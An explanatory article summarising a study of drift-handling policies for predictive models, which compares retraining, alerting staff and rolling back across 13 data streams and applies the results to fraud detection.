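Most research on drift assumes that an alarm should lead to retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that can also alert staff or return to the previous model. It retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels for the new training data have arrived, and the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is an alarm but the other conditions are not met, the system alerts staff and keeps the current model.

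A new model first handles 20% of the items, then all of them, while the old one stays available. The system rolls back if the new model does worse than the old one by a set margin, if it does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or if the input data appear corrupted. The corruption check, which needs no labels, looks for missing values, features stuck at a constant value and sudden jumps in a feature's average. In the tests, it caught 99.9% of obviously corrupted rows but only 0.5% of those the researchers designed to evade it.

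This caution takes time because the system has to wait for labels before retraining and again in each of the two trial stages. In the tests, labels arrived after 800 items, and a full cycle took about 6,400 items. A shop that relied on disputes with a 60-day delay would spend six months just waiting for labels. Its new model could easily be out of date before the trial ended, so the shop would have to use reviewers' faster verdicts instead.

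The three-response system did not always beat simpler policies, although Sadeghian and colleagues had expected it to. They tested the policies on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, weather, flight delays and insect sensors. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. When the penalty for retraining once equaled that for one wrong prediction, the best policy on almost every stream was to retrain either on a fixed schedule or after every alarm.

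The new system did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, there was a range of costs in which it clearly beat scheduled retraining, retraining after every alarm and doing nothing:

| Data stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types, with gradual change added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with sudden change added | 237 to 961 |
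| Electricity prices, with corrupted data and then sudden change | 41 to 1,013 |

Below these ranges, retraining more often was better, and above them, never retraining was better. The other nine streams had no such range or gave inconsistent results across runs.

The safeguards often made results worse overall. When retraining took few resources, removing the trial stages and the option to roll back improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trials screened out many new models that would have helped. On the stream with hidden corruption, the system rolled back about nine times per run, yet it scored about 25,800 lower than a simple policy of retraining after every alarm, a gap equal to roughly 5% of the stream's items. The system did avoid many early retrainings. On the electricity data with an added sudden change, it retrained twice per run before that change, while the simple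 policy retrained 17 times.

A policy that took the cost into account was a strong competitor. It retrained only when

estimated loss of accuracy × average number of items between alarms ≥ cost of retraining

If a model has lost 5 percentage points of accuracy and alarms come 4,000 items apart, retraining should prevent about 200 errors, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than those errors would. This policy beat the three-response system on 10 of the 13 streams when retraining cost the equivalent of ten errors or less. When retraining cost the equivalent of 1,000 errors, the policy did better on seven streams and worse on five.

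The results favour frequent retraining, without waiting for alarms, for a shop that loses €200 on each missed fraud and can retrain overnight for €50. A bank that spends €50,000 on testing and approving each new model spends as much as 250 such frauds would cost, so a more cautious policy may suit it better. These comparisons are rough because the tests weighted every error equally and eventually revealed every outcome, which a review queue does not do.

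Review teams can also obtain new labels as soon as an alarm sounds, an option that Sadeghian and colleagues did not test. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (2023) proposes a method for choosing which unlabelled items people should check to find groups where a model fails. Even without such a method, staff could review 200 recent items with high values of the feature that set off the alarm and get an answer the same day.

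If a software fault has blanked the feature, engineers should repair the data feed and keep the faulty records out of the training data. If items with high values fail less often than they used to, the team can reduce that feature's weight at once and retrain when it has enough new labels. A rollback makes sense if the trouble began with a new model, but it is unlikely to help if fraudsters have changed their methods, because the older model learned from even older fraud.
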